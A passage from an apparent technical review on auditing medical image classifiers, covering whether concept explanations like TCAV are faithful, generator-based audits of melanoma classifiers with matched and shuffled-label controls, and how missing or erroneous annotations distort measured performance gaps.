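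The researchers formed that slice, the outlier group, by pooling every cluster with fewer than ten images, so its members have unusual profiles but not necessarily the same one. Across three diseases and three outside datasets, the group's AUROC was below the overall value in seven cases and above it in two. On new CheXpert images, the classifier did about as well on the outliers as on the other clusters, which suggests that it performs worse on profiles absent from its training data.

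The comparison with the metadata subgroups gives neither the size of the outlier group nor a confidence interval. If the group contained 15 diseased and 15 disease-free images, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.645 would be about 0.20, so chance could explain the whole gap. With 50 of each, the margin would be about 0.11, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

A hospital can still use an unnamed slice of this kind. It can calculate the frequency profile of a new X-ray before the classifier reads it, and send images with unusual profiles to a radiologist. To find the cause, an auditor could check whether the outliers come from the same scanner or software version, if those details are on record.

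## Do concept explanations identify what the classifier really uses?

After an auditor finds a slice where the classifier fails, a concept explanation may suggest why. The explanation is faithful if it reflects how the classifier reached its predictions. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing. If TCAV identifies hair as a reason for missed melanomas, a dermatologist may well believe it even if the classifier doesn't use hair.

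### How a correct calculation can mislead

A concept that the classifier doesn't use can get a high TCAV score if it often occurs with one that the classifier does use. Suppose a network's embedding has two numbers, the first for ulcers and the second for crusts, and only the first affects the output for "malignant". The gradient is then (1, 0). Ulcers often have crusts, so many example images of crusts also show ulcers, and the CAV for crusts might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The sensitivity S is then 0.6 for every image, so crusts get the maximum TCAV score of 1 although they have no effect on the output.

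Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such a vector entangled. By their definition, the CAV for crusts is entangled with ulcers if every image with an ulcer lies further along it than every image without one. They re-examined a published use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable. The choice of images without the concept also strongly affected what a CAV meant. They recommend checking that CAVs for related concepts are related as an auditor would expect.

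A network can also encode a concept without using it. In the example, a simple classifier could read crusts perfectly from the second number, which the output ignores. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, showed how this can mislead an audit. They trained a melanoma classifier on ordinary skin images, then audited it on images to which they had added an artificial microscope lens. The lens had never appeared in training, so the classifier could not have learned it as a shortcut. One audit method was a linear probe, which measures how well a simple classifier can predict a concept from the embedding. By this measure, the lens's importance rose as its correlation with melanoma in the audit images increased, reaching up to 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. Its importance was also substantial under two methods based on CAVs.

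The researchers' own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's embeddings each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens, even when the lens's correlation with melanoma was 0.94. The early layers encoded the lens, but the later ones filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, the lens still explained a large share of the variation all the way to the output.

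When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one, which could hide a weaker concept that the network uses. In simulations with known answers, its error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

### Early warnings

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on networks with planted shortcuts. One task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to the training images of children before puberty. Adding these signals to other images changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases, which confirmed that the networks relied on them.

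TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it performed poorly on the blur even then. When they left the planted signal out of the tested concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not distinguish a network with a shortcut from a normal one, so an auditor who never thought to test for hospital tags would have had no warning.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, people who saw TCAV results gave a median rating of 3 without a warning about possible shortcuts and 2 with one. No other explanation method led people to reject these classifiers, even with the warning.

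*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also noted that the field had no agreed way to compare explanation methods.

Another problem is that explanations can change with the probe dataset, the set of annotated images used to define the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

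The CAVs also differed between the datasets. For 32 concepts in both, the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each recognised its concept well in its own dataset (average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88). A CAV can therefore separate its example images accurately even when its direction depends mostly on where the images came from. In a medical audit, a CAV for ulcers learned from clinic photographs might represent something other than ulcers in magnified images from another hospital.

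Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five concepts, including toilet and shower, were harder to learn than the class itself. A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers recommend using probe images similar to the training data and only concepts that are easy to learn. Their experiments used everyday scenes and birds, but the advice is relevant to faint signs in medical images.

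### Measuring faithfulness

One way to test an explanation is to see whether its concepts and weights are enough to reproduce the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, propose a measure of this kind called SURF. For each class i, it calculates a score from the explanation alone:

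ŷ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>i,k</sub> c<sub>i,k</sub>

Here c<sub>i,k</sub> is how strongly the image shows concept k, and α<sub>i,k</sub> is how important that concept is for the class. SURF compares these scores with the classifier's own. One of its two error measures converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier gives "malignant" 0.9 and "benign" 0.1, while the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. An error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and the maximum is 1.

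Kumar and Ahuja first tested the SURF measure. They built a perfect explanation from the classifier's own final layer, then randomized its importance values, and finally randomized its concepts too. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then 0.883. An earlier measure trains a small extra network to connect the concepts to the output. With one version of that measure, the fully random explanation matched the classifier's top class 97.6% of the time, while the perfect one matched it only 9.0% of the time.

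They then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, allowing each five concepts per class. These are some of the results for a classifier of everyday objects:

| Explanation | Same top class as the classifier | Rank correlation across classes | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 100% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Correct concepts, random importance | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
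| ICE, an earlier method | 98.9% | 0.09 | 0.628 |
| Sparse autoencoder, the most faithful method | 99.2% | 0.37 | 0.195 |

An explanation can agree with nearly every prediction even if its importance values are random. This is a particular concern in an audit, which uses those values to decide which concept matters. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

The benchmark has no medical images and covers only the final layer. SURF also tests only whether a set of directions reproduces the output. It doesn't check whether each direction is named correctly, so an explanation could score perfectly even if a direction that represents crusts is labeled "ulcer".

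*ConceptSMILE* (2026) checks named concepts in medical images by masking the region that shows a concept and measuring how the response changes. One approach was more faithful on lesions in several datasets, while another was more consistent on blood vessels, so faithfulness on one concept doesn't guarantee faithfulness on another. Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests in general, because deleting a concept may alter others and produce unrealistic inputs on which a network behaves unpredictably.

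### An image generator with seven knobs

A more direct test is to use classifiers whose target is known. Rahman and colleagues did this for an audit of melanoma classifiers. They trained an image generator on magnified skin images, with one adjustable input, or "knob", for each of the seven signs in a checklist that dermatologists use:

- pigment network (a grid of brown lines)
- blue-whitish veil
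- vascular structures (visible blood vessels)
- pigmentation
- streaks
- dots and globules
- regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred)

To test a classifier, the researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six settings, the starting noise and the target colour fixed. They measured how much the classifier's log odds of melanoma changed. If raising the pigmentation setting consistently raises the log odds, the classifier responds to something that this setting changes.

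The generator first had to be corrected because at least 78% of its typical melanoma and benign images had an overall colour outside the normal range of real ones. The researchers traced this to the starting noise, and adjusting that noise reduced the share to 7–13%.

A second model, trained separately on expert labels, then scored the signs to check whether the knobs worked. For four signs (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures), the intended knob raised the score more than any other knob did. But these four knobs also changed the scores for other signs. The pigmentation knob, for example, raised the veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation score by only 3.2.

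### Why the first test failed

The researchers trained control classifiers to detect one sign instead of melanoma. If the audit worked, the knob for that sign should have the largest effect. Before the first run, they specified in the code that each control had to pass in at least three of four sets of generated images.

The first controls compared the quarter of training images that scored highest for a sign with the quarter that scored lowest. The pigmentation control passed in all four sets, but the veil control failed in all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule.

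The veil control was a poor test. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5, so most images in the "high" group had almost no veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. A classifier could separate them using blood vessels, and the vascular knob moved this control by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil knob. The weak veil knob may also have contributed to the failure.

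TCAV passed the same control because its example images of veils came from the same scores as the control's labels, so veils were confused with the same other signs in both. A badly designed control can therefore lead auditors to reject a sound method and accept a misleading one.

### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues replaced these controls with matched ones, pairing each image that scored high for the target sign with one that scored low for it but had similar scores for the other six signs and the same melanoma label. The two images in each pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target sign and by no more than 0.16 in any other matched variable. A classifier trained on these pairs has little to learn from except the target sign and any unmeasured features that accompany it.

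They trained four classifiers for each of the four signs they could successfully adjust. The table compares their audit with two versions of TCAV and with a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept scores of real images.

| Method | Targets recovered | Agreement between retrained classifiers | Relative effect on a shuffled-label classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
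| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Linear model of concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between the results for classifiers with the same design but different random starts. The last column gives the largest effect on a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels, as a fraction of the typical largest effect on real melanoma classifiers. This fraction is adjusted for differences in how widely the classifiers' outputs vary.

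The score of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence than 16 independent successes, because the four classifiers for each sign learned from the same image pairs. The labels also came from the model used to train the generator on the concepts, so the labels and the generator could share the same errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from the second model. The audit recovered all 12 targets for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation, but regression structures had only 37 pairs, too few for a test.

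TCAV's failures depended strongly on the type of network. It recovered 11 of 12 targets in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and none of 4 in ViT-B/16, a transformer. The study tested only particular layers and settings, so other versions of TCAV may do better.

The linear model's perfect score also calls for some caution, because its main weakness is that it can confuse concepts that occur together, and matching deliberately removes most of that overlap. On the real melanoma classifiers, the linear model ranked vascular structures first, whereas the generator audit ranked pigmentation first.

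### Classifiers that learned nothing

An explanation method should also report little when there is little to find. An auditor can check this by shuffling the diagnoses among the training images, which breaks the connection between image and label, then training a classifier on the shuffled data and applying the method to it.

With a single shuffled-label classifier, the largest effect in the generator audit was 47% of the typical value for melanoma classifiers, as the table shows, which is above the limit of 25% set in advance. The researchers had adjusted this figure because the classifier's outputs hardly varied from image to image. Before the adjustment, it was 2%. No method met the limit after the adjustment.

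They then increased the number of shuffled-label classifiers to 18. The significance test flagged 13% of the effects as positive, when a reliable test should flag at most 5%. Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 classifiers. Under the rule for the control classifiers, four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector.

The test went wrong because it treated each generated image sequence as an independent observation. A network can respond consistently to a darker image without having learned anything about melanoma, and adding more sequences only makes that accidental response look more certain. The auditor has to compare classifiers to learn whether training produced the response.

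Rahman and colleagues found that a standardised margin worked better:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's outputs on real images

In an invented example, a control has effects of 6.0 for the target and 2.0 for the next knob, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so its margin is (6.0 − 2.0) / 4.0 = 1.0. A shuffled-label classifier has effects of 0.10 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so its margin is 0.1. The target ranks first in both cases, but only the control has a large margin.

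The margin separated all eight controls from every shuffled-label classifier for both pigment network and vascular structures, and seven of eight for pigmentation. For regression structures, it was close to zero. The researchers introduced the margin after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new classifiers.

### What did the pigmentation knob change?

Increasing pigmentation raised the log odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images, by 3.12 on average. An increase of that size would raise a predicted melanoma probability of 5% to 54%. The log odds also rose in all six classifiers trained on another collection, HAM10000, by 4.01 on average.

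In the six ISIC networks compared with shuffled-label classifiers, the effect was about four times those classifiers' average response, after allowing for output variation. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to respond to something the knob changes. The finding for regression structures was weaker and did not hold on HAM10000.

Establishing that pigmentation was the cause is harder, because the knob also changed the veil and other signs. When the researchers used a statistical model to divide the effect among the measured changes, the veil accounted for 3% to 18%, while pigmentation and overall colour contributed more. The effect also remained in all six networks in 31 image sequences selected because pigmentation changed more than any other sign. But the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the responses, so something unmeasured could also be involved.

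These side effects can hide an influence as well as exaggerate one. The statistical model estimates that the vascular change itself added between 0.40 and 1.25 to the log odds, but the vascular knob also weakened other signs, which cancelled part of the increase. The knob therefore raised the log odds by only 0.29 on average, which makes blood vessels seem unimportant.

Dermatologists also use pigmentation, so a classifier's response to it is not necessarily a fault. DeGrave and colleagues found the same influence in other classifiers. Rahman and colleagues didn't examine whether this influence causes errors. An auditor could check whether the classifier misses more pale melanomas than dark ones and raises more false alarms on dark benign lesions. The generated images are only 128 pixels wide and no expert rated them in this study, so a dermatologist should also look at them.

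### A planted green dot

*DDxBasis* provides another test with a known answer. In its strong version, the researchers drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in the training set. In the weak version, the dot was smaller and appeared on 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the other lesions. The earlier test with moved dots had shown that the classifiers relied on the dot, so a faithful explanation had to reveal it.

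The classifier uses 144 concepts that it learns without annotations. The method groups them into a few axes, each contrasting two sets of concepts. The contributions of the axes, plus a fixed amount for each class, add up exactly to the classifier's output. The researchers ran the classifier on each image with and without the dot and divided the increase in evidence for melanoma among the axes. One end of a single axis accounted for 83% of the increase for the strong dot and 74% for the weak one. It took 12 individual concepts to account for 80% of the increase, and few of these were the same when the researchers retrained the network.

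An image-text model then ranked a list of clinical terms, artefacts and dots in six colours as names for that end of the axis. It ranked "a green dot" first in all three training runs. The list included the right answer, as in the TCAV experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

The researchers also removed the axis by replacing its contribution with a constant. This test gives stronger evidence than the axis's name, because accuracy should recover if the axis carries the shortcut. On test images with the dot moved to other diagnoses, balanced accuracy rose from 58.1% to 78.0% for the strong dot, recovering about four fifths of the loss. For the weak dot, it rose from 75.3% to 80.5%, recovering less than half of the loss. Removing the best of the other axes slightly reduced accuracy.

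The same study shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a classifier uses everything it encodes. Five axes were strongly related to how the image was acquired or to its context, such as the X-ray view or the rotation of the film. The researchers measured how much AUROC depended on whether each factor agreed with the usual pattern of diagnoses. AUROC was 0.88 when the X-ray view agreed with that pattern and 0.66 when it did not. For film rotation, the difference was 0.05, just below the researchers' preset threshold for reliance. Some of the gap for the X-ray view could reflect how ill the patients were, because sicker patients are more likely to have bedside X-rays.

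### Testing the method before the model

These results suggest a practical rule. Before trusting a concept explanation, an auditor should run the same method on classifiers with a known target and on classifiers that learned nothing:

1. Train several classifiers to detect a single concept, using image pairs matched on the other concepts. Check the matching with a second set of labels.
2. Train other classifiers of the same design on shuffled diagnoses.
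3. Run the explanation method on both groups with the settings planned for the audit, including the same layer and probe images.
4. Use the method for a concept only if it recovers the known target and gives a clearly smaller effect for the shuffled-label classifiers.
5. Run it on the classifier under audit and compare the result with the shuffled-label group.

The number of shuffled-label classifiers, R, limits how strong the evidence can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), which occurs when the audited classifier has a larger effect than all of them. With 18 shuffled-label classifiers, that minimum is 0.053, so an auditor needs at least 19 to reach 0.05. Testing seven concepts with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 139. The computation need not be prohibitive, as Rahman and colleagues ran their audits on two modest graphics processors.

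A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product, so its control classifiers may have a different design from the product's. TCAV's results on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 show how much this difference can matter. The hospital can still run exactly the same test on the product and the controls if it uses a method that needs only images and the classifier's outputs, such as the generator audit.

It is also easier to identify a feature when it is the only one a control classifier learned than when it is one of many. An auditor can make the test harder by planting a shortcut at several strengths. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images that showed the microscope lens from 0% to 90%, and ICON's importance score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. A series like this shows roughly how strong a shortcut has to be before the method detects it.

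## What does an audit miss when annotations are incomplete?

An audit compares groups of images and relies on annotations to put each image in the right group. The attribute that defines a group may never have been recorded, or the auditor may read a blank cell as "absent" when it means "not checked". Values may be missing more often for some patients than for others. The concept annotations or the reference labels may also be wrong. Most of these problems hide a failure or make it look smaller, but some can create an apparent performance gap between groups where none exists.

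The calculations below use the earlier ink example, in which a classifier misses 24 of 60 melanomas with ink (40%) and 24 of 240 without ink (10%).

### Attributes that nobody recorded

An auditor can't filter a dataset by an attribute that nobody recorded. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. They trained a classifier on 11,259 skin images, most of them magnified, to distinguish melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, moles and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths). When they tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil, its sensitivity for melanoma fell from 67% to 41%, and it classified 43% of the melanomas as moles.

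The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell by 19 percentage points on average over the four diagnoses. It still fell by 15 points when the researchers drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both collections, so the different mix of diagnoses explains only part of the drop. They looked at some of the misclassified images and found no single recurring artefact. But they had no annotations for hair, glare, rulers or background objects, so they did not attribute the errors to any of these.

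That was the right decision, but it leaves a developer without a remedy. The Brazilian collection contains only 52 melanomas. The classifier detected about 21 of them and mistook about 22 for moles. A dermatologist could annotate all 52 for artefacts quite quickly, although groups this small would reveal only a large difference in how often artefacts appear.

The study also had no usable skin-tone data, so it draws no conclusions about skin tone. A longer list of attributes helps but doesn't guarantee an explanation. CheXpert Plus has more than 80 annotated factors, but Bissoto and colleagues still could not explain several of their slices.

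### Blanks read as "absent"

Some datasets record a concept when someone notices it and otherwise leave its cell blank. Suppose half of the ink marks are unrecorded, whether or not the classifier misses the melanoma, and the auditor reads every blank as "no ink".

| | Missed | All melanomas | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ink | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Recorded as no ink | 24 + 12 = 36 | 240 + 30 = 270 | 13.3% |

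The gap falls only slightly, from 30 percentage points to about 27, because the 30 unrecorded images make up just a ninth of the comparison group. The recorded number of misses with ink falls much more, from 24 to 12, so the auditor would underestimate by about half how many misses fixing the problem could prevent.

Missing annotations shrink the measured gap more when the concept is common. In the chest-drain study, the network missed 1% of the pneumothoraces with drains and 15% of those without. If 80% of cases had a drain and half of the drains were unrecorded, two thirds of the apparently drain-free cases would actually have one. The miss rate for this apparently drain-free group would be (40 × 1% + 20 × 15%) / 60, or 5.7%, and the measured gap would fall from 14 points to less than 5.

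### Values missing more often in some patients

An auditor can instead leave out images with missing annotations, but this can distort the results if those images differ from the rest. Shakir and colleagues excluded 357 photographs without a recorded sex from their comparison of men and women. Their published counts show that the excluded photographs were far from a random selection.

| Diagnosis | All photographs | With sex recorded |
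|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 845 | 845 |
| Melanoma | 52 | 52 |
| Mole | 244 | 75 |
| Benign keratosis | 235 | 47 |

Every photograph without a recorded sex shows a benign lesion, so the comparison between men and women includes every cancer but only a quarter of the benign lesions (76 from women and 46 from men). A likely reason for the missing records is that doctors kept fuller records for lesions they biopsied, which included all of the cancers.

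Incomplete annotations affect the results, since the published figures by age and sex imply an accuracy of about 61% on photographs with a recorded sex and 69% on those without. The average F1 score was 46% for women and 37% for men, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Precision for moles and keratoses falls when the test set contains fewer of them, so part of the difference may reflect the smaller number of benign lesions from men.

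Whether leaving out blanks causes a problem depends on why they are blank. The ink example shows three possibilities:

| Images that annotators skip | Miss rate with ink | Miss rate without ink | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Half of all inked images | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| Half of all misses | 25% | 5.3% | 6 |
| Half of the misses with ink | 25% | 10% | 3 |

If annotators skip inked images whether or not the classifier missed them, the miss rates stay correct but become less precise. If they skip half of all misses, perhaps because those images are blurred, the gap between the miss rates shrinks to 20 points, but the odds ratio stays correct. If they skip only misses with ink, the gap and the odds ratio are both wrong. An auditor can't tell from the completed rows alone which images were skipped or why.

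### Wrong concept annotations

An annotator who fills in every cell will still make mistakes. Suppose the annotator detects ink with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The annotator then finds ink on 42 of the 60 inked melanomas and wrongly reports it on 24 of the 240 without ink. Assume for now that these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

| Annotation | Truly ink | Truly no ink | Missed by the classifier | Miss rate |
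|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 42 | 24 | 42 × 0.4 + 24 × 0.1 = 19.2 | 19.2 / 66 = 29.1% |
| No ink | 18 | 216 | 18 × 0.4 + 216 × 0.1 = 28.8 | 28.8 / 234 = 12.3% |

The gap falls from 30 points to about 17, because each group now contains some images that belong in the other. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (P<sub>ink</sub> + P<sub>no ink</sub> − 1)

where P<sub>ink</sub> is the share of "ink" annotations that are right (42 of 66, or 0.64) and P<sub>no ink</sub> is the share of "no ink" annotations that are right (216 of 234, or 0.92).

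For rare concepts, false positives cause most of the error. If only five of the 300 melanomas had a tattoo, the same annotator would report about 33 tattoos, of which only three or four would be real. A true gap of 30 points would then appear as a gap of 3.

Automatic annotation can be less accurate than this. MONET's mean AUROC of 0.766 corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 40% at a specificity of 90%, if the scores for images with and without a concept follow bell curves of equal width. At those rates, the ink gap would shrink to about 11 points.

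These calculations no longer hold if the annotator's mistakes are related to the classifier's. Suppose instead that the classifier misses 20% of melanomas whether or not ink is present, or 12 of 60 with ink and 48 of 240 without. A reviewer looking for the cause studies the missed melanomas closely and finds all the ink there, but glances at the detected ones and overlooks the ink in half of those that have it.

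| Annotation | Missed | Detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| No ink | 48 | 24 + 192 = 216 | 18% |

The reviewer's annotations alone created the 15-point gap. Hiding the predictions from annotators prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help when the same property, such as blur, makes an image hard for both the annotator and the classifier. Models that annotate images from the classifier's own embedding, as LADDER does, can also make related mistakes.

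### Correct diagnoses based on wrong concepts

Wrong concept values are a particular problem when the classifier bases its diagnosis on them. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in methods that predict one concept at a time and stop once they have enough for a diagnosis. With the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept. An auditor who filtered images by whether the diagnosis was correct would count all of these as successes.

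The average covers retinal photographs, breast ultrasound, magnified skin images, knee X-rays and blood smears. Four methods correctly diagnosed melanoma in one skin image, but three of them relied on a sign that the concept predictor had got wrong.

ReCAP reduces the problem in three ways:

- **Abstention:** It runs the concept predictor several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results vary too much, it records the concept as unknown.
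- **Selection:** It chooses the concept whose answer it expects to separate patients with different diagnoses best, taking the chance of an "unknown" into account.
- **Pruning:** After reaching a diagnosis, it drops any concept that hardly affects the result.

With ReCAP, the share of correct diagnoses that relied on a wrong concept fell to 9.6%. Average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.8%, and the number of concepts in an explanation fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

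Shorter explanations probably account for most of the improvement, since each extra concept is another chance to be wrong. If mistakes were independent and equally likely for every concept, the two percentages would correspond to error rates of about 6.5% and 5% per concept. Using two concepts instead of 4.7 would then reduce the 27.1% to about 13% without making any concept more reliable. However, ReCAP still did better on the blood smears when Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compared methods using the same number of concepts.

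Abstention works only if the predictor tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Two earlier methods that also accounted for uncertainty relied on a wrong concept in 30% and 33% of correct diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for the method that ignored uncertainty.

### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

Wrong reference labels change which predictions count as errors. Inked lesions may have more reliable diagnoses than the rest, because more of them are biopsied. Suppose 30 benign lesions without ink are mislabelled as melanomas. If the classifier correctly calls 27 of them benign, the audit counts those 27 as misses. The measured miss rate without ink then rises from 10% to 19% (51 of 270), and the gap between lesions with and without ink falls to 21 points.

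Görge and colleagues used ScrutinAI to examine this problem on their 490 head CT scans. Three senior radiologists had labelled each scan independently. The study treats a fourth set of labels, combined from the work of three other radiologists, as a fourth reader. The network's accuracy ranged from 88% to 92.4%, depending on which reader supplied the reference labels. The researchers then counted how many readers had reported bleeding on each scan.

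| Readers who reported bleeding | Scans | Scans the network flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 12% |

The paper prints 61% and 44% for the last two rows, which doesn't match its own counts.

The network's sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how many readers must agree before a scan counts as positive. It is 77% if one reader is enough, 85% if two must agree, 91% for three and 96% for all four. However, requiring all four means that the 39 scans flagged by the network and by one, two or three readers count as false alarms.

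The counts don't show who was right when the radiologists disagreed. A bleed that only one radiologist reported may be real but faint, or an artefact. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart. An auditor could repeat the analysis on scans with unanimous labels, but this would remove many of the hardest scans and make the network look better than it would in a hospital.

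For pathology, Homeyer and colleagues recommend using several annotators from different hospitals and documenting any remaining disagreement and the reason for it. An auditor can then check whether a gap holds under each annotator's labels. If the gap appears under only one annotator's labels, those labels are a likely cause.

### Keeping "unknown" as a category

The simplest remedy for missing annotations is to record them as "unknown" and report that group separately. Shakir and colleagues did something similar inside their classifier by filling in missing metadata with typical values and marking each one, so the network could distinguish estimates from recorded values. In an audit, the "unknown" group keeps unlabelled images out of the comparison group. But to treat the remaining gap as the true one, the auditor must still assume that the unknown images resemble the others.

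Best-case and worst-case bounds avoid that assumption. To find the smallest possible gap, the auditor labels each image with unknown ink status as inked if the classifier detected the melanoma and as ink-free if the classifier missed it. Reversing these labels gives the largest possible gap. The table shows the bounds for 20 and 100 unknown images among the 300 melanomas.

| | 20 unknown | 100 unknown |
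|---|---|---|
| Missed, with ink | 20 of 50 | 16 of 40 |
| Missed, without ink | 23 of 230 | 16 of 160 |
| Missed, unknown | 5 of 20 | 16 of 100 |
| Smallest possible gap | 20/65 − 28/235 = 19 points | 16/124 − 32/176 = −5 points |
| Largest possible gap | 25/55 − 23/245 = 36 points | 32/56 − 16/244 = 51 points |

With 20 images missing annotations, the missing data can't account for the whole gap, but with 100, the classifier might do slightly better on inked melanomas. The bounds hold only if the existing annotations and reference labels are right. They also don't include chance variation, so the auditor needs confidence intervals too.

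### Labelling a random sample

When the bounds are too wide, an expert can label some of the unknown images. The auditor should choose them at random, so that each image has a known chance of selection, and weight each one by the inverse of that chance. If the expert labels 25 of the 100 unknown melanomas, each one stands for four. This example uses the typical result of such a draw:

| | In the sample | Estimate for all 100 | Already annotated | Total |
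|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, ink | 2 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Missed, no ink | 2 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Detected, ink | 3 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Detected, no ink | 18 | 72 | 144 | 216 |

The estimated miss rates are again 40% and 10%, but the sample contains only five inked images, so a different draw would give somewhat different estimates. A better design would label all 16 unknown misses, each with a weight of 1, and use the remaining nine labels on a random sample of the 84 detected melanomas, each with a weight of 84/9. The weights correct for labeling misses at a higher rate than detected melanomas.

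This method assumes that the expert can see whether ink is present. If the original annotators left images unlabeled because they were too blurred to judge, a second look may not help. With a convenience sample, such as the first 25 images in a folder, the auditor doesn't know what chance the other images had of being chosen, and all 25 may come from one hospital.

### Finding more images from a few examples

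Random sampling is inefficient for rare artefacts. If 1% of images show a pacemaker, an expert has to look at about 100 to find one. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start instead from a few known examples and use the classifier to search for more:

1. Train a CAV for the artefact on the known examples.
2. Give every image the score s = h · a(x), where h is the CAV and a(x) is the image's embedding. A high score means that the artefact is likely to be present.
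3. Have a person check the highest-scoring images that don't yet have the artefact label, and correct their labels.
4. Retrain the CAV on the corrected labels and repeat.

An auditor can find the first few examples by clustering explanations within one diagnosis and looking for unusual groups. In a melanoma classifier, clustering heat maps of the input revealed a black circle that always appeared in the same place. Rulers appear in different places from image to image, so they formed a group only when the researchers clustered explanations from inside the network. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign.

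The researchers tested their approach on four medical tasks, using artefacts already present in the images and others that they added themselves.

| Task | Artefacts already present | Artefact added |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in skin images (ISIC 2019) | Plasters, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope |
| Abnormalities in endoscopy images of the gut (HyperKvasir) | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
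| Enlarged heart on chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| Heart disease in electrical recordings (PTB-XL) | None studied | Noise at the start of one signal |

In the image tasks, CAVs generally ranked images with an artefact higher than individual neurons did, although only CAVs from later layers could find pacemakers. Among images without a ruler or pacemaker label, the highest-scoring examples shown did contain the artefact, which the original annotators had missed. The method can therefore find mistakes in existing annotations as well as add missing ones. Such mistakes also make the method's measured accuracy too low, because a correctly retrieved ruler counts as an error if the original label is wrong.

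Pahde and colleagues then used several methods to stop the image classifiers from relying on the added artefacts. All of them improved accuracy on test images in which the artefact appeared in every class. With one method, which corrects only the images that seem to contain the artefact, accuracy was 92% on images with the timestamp and 97% on images without it. For the microscope circle, the figures were 60% and 87%, so the melanoma classifier still depended heavily on the circle.

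The main limitation for an audit is that a person checks only the high-scoring images. Artefacts that look different from the first examples may score low and remain unlabelled, and nobody knows how many there are. The CAV also uses the classifier's own embedding, so it may miss artefacts in the same images that the classifier gets wrong, which could distort the gap. An auditor can address both problems by also labelling a random sample of low-scoring images, including some misses and some correct predictions.

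### Correcting a model's annotations

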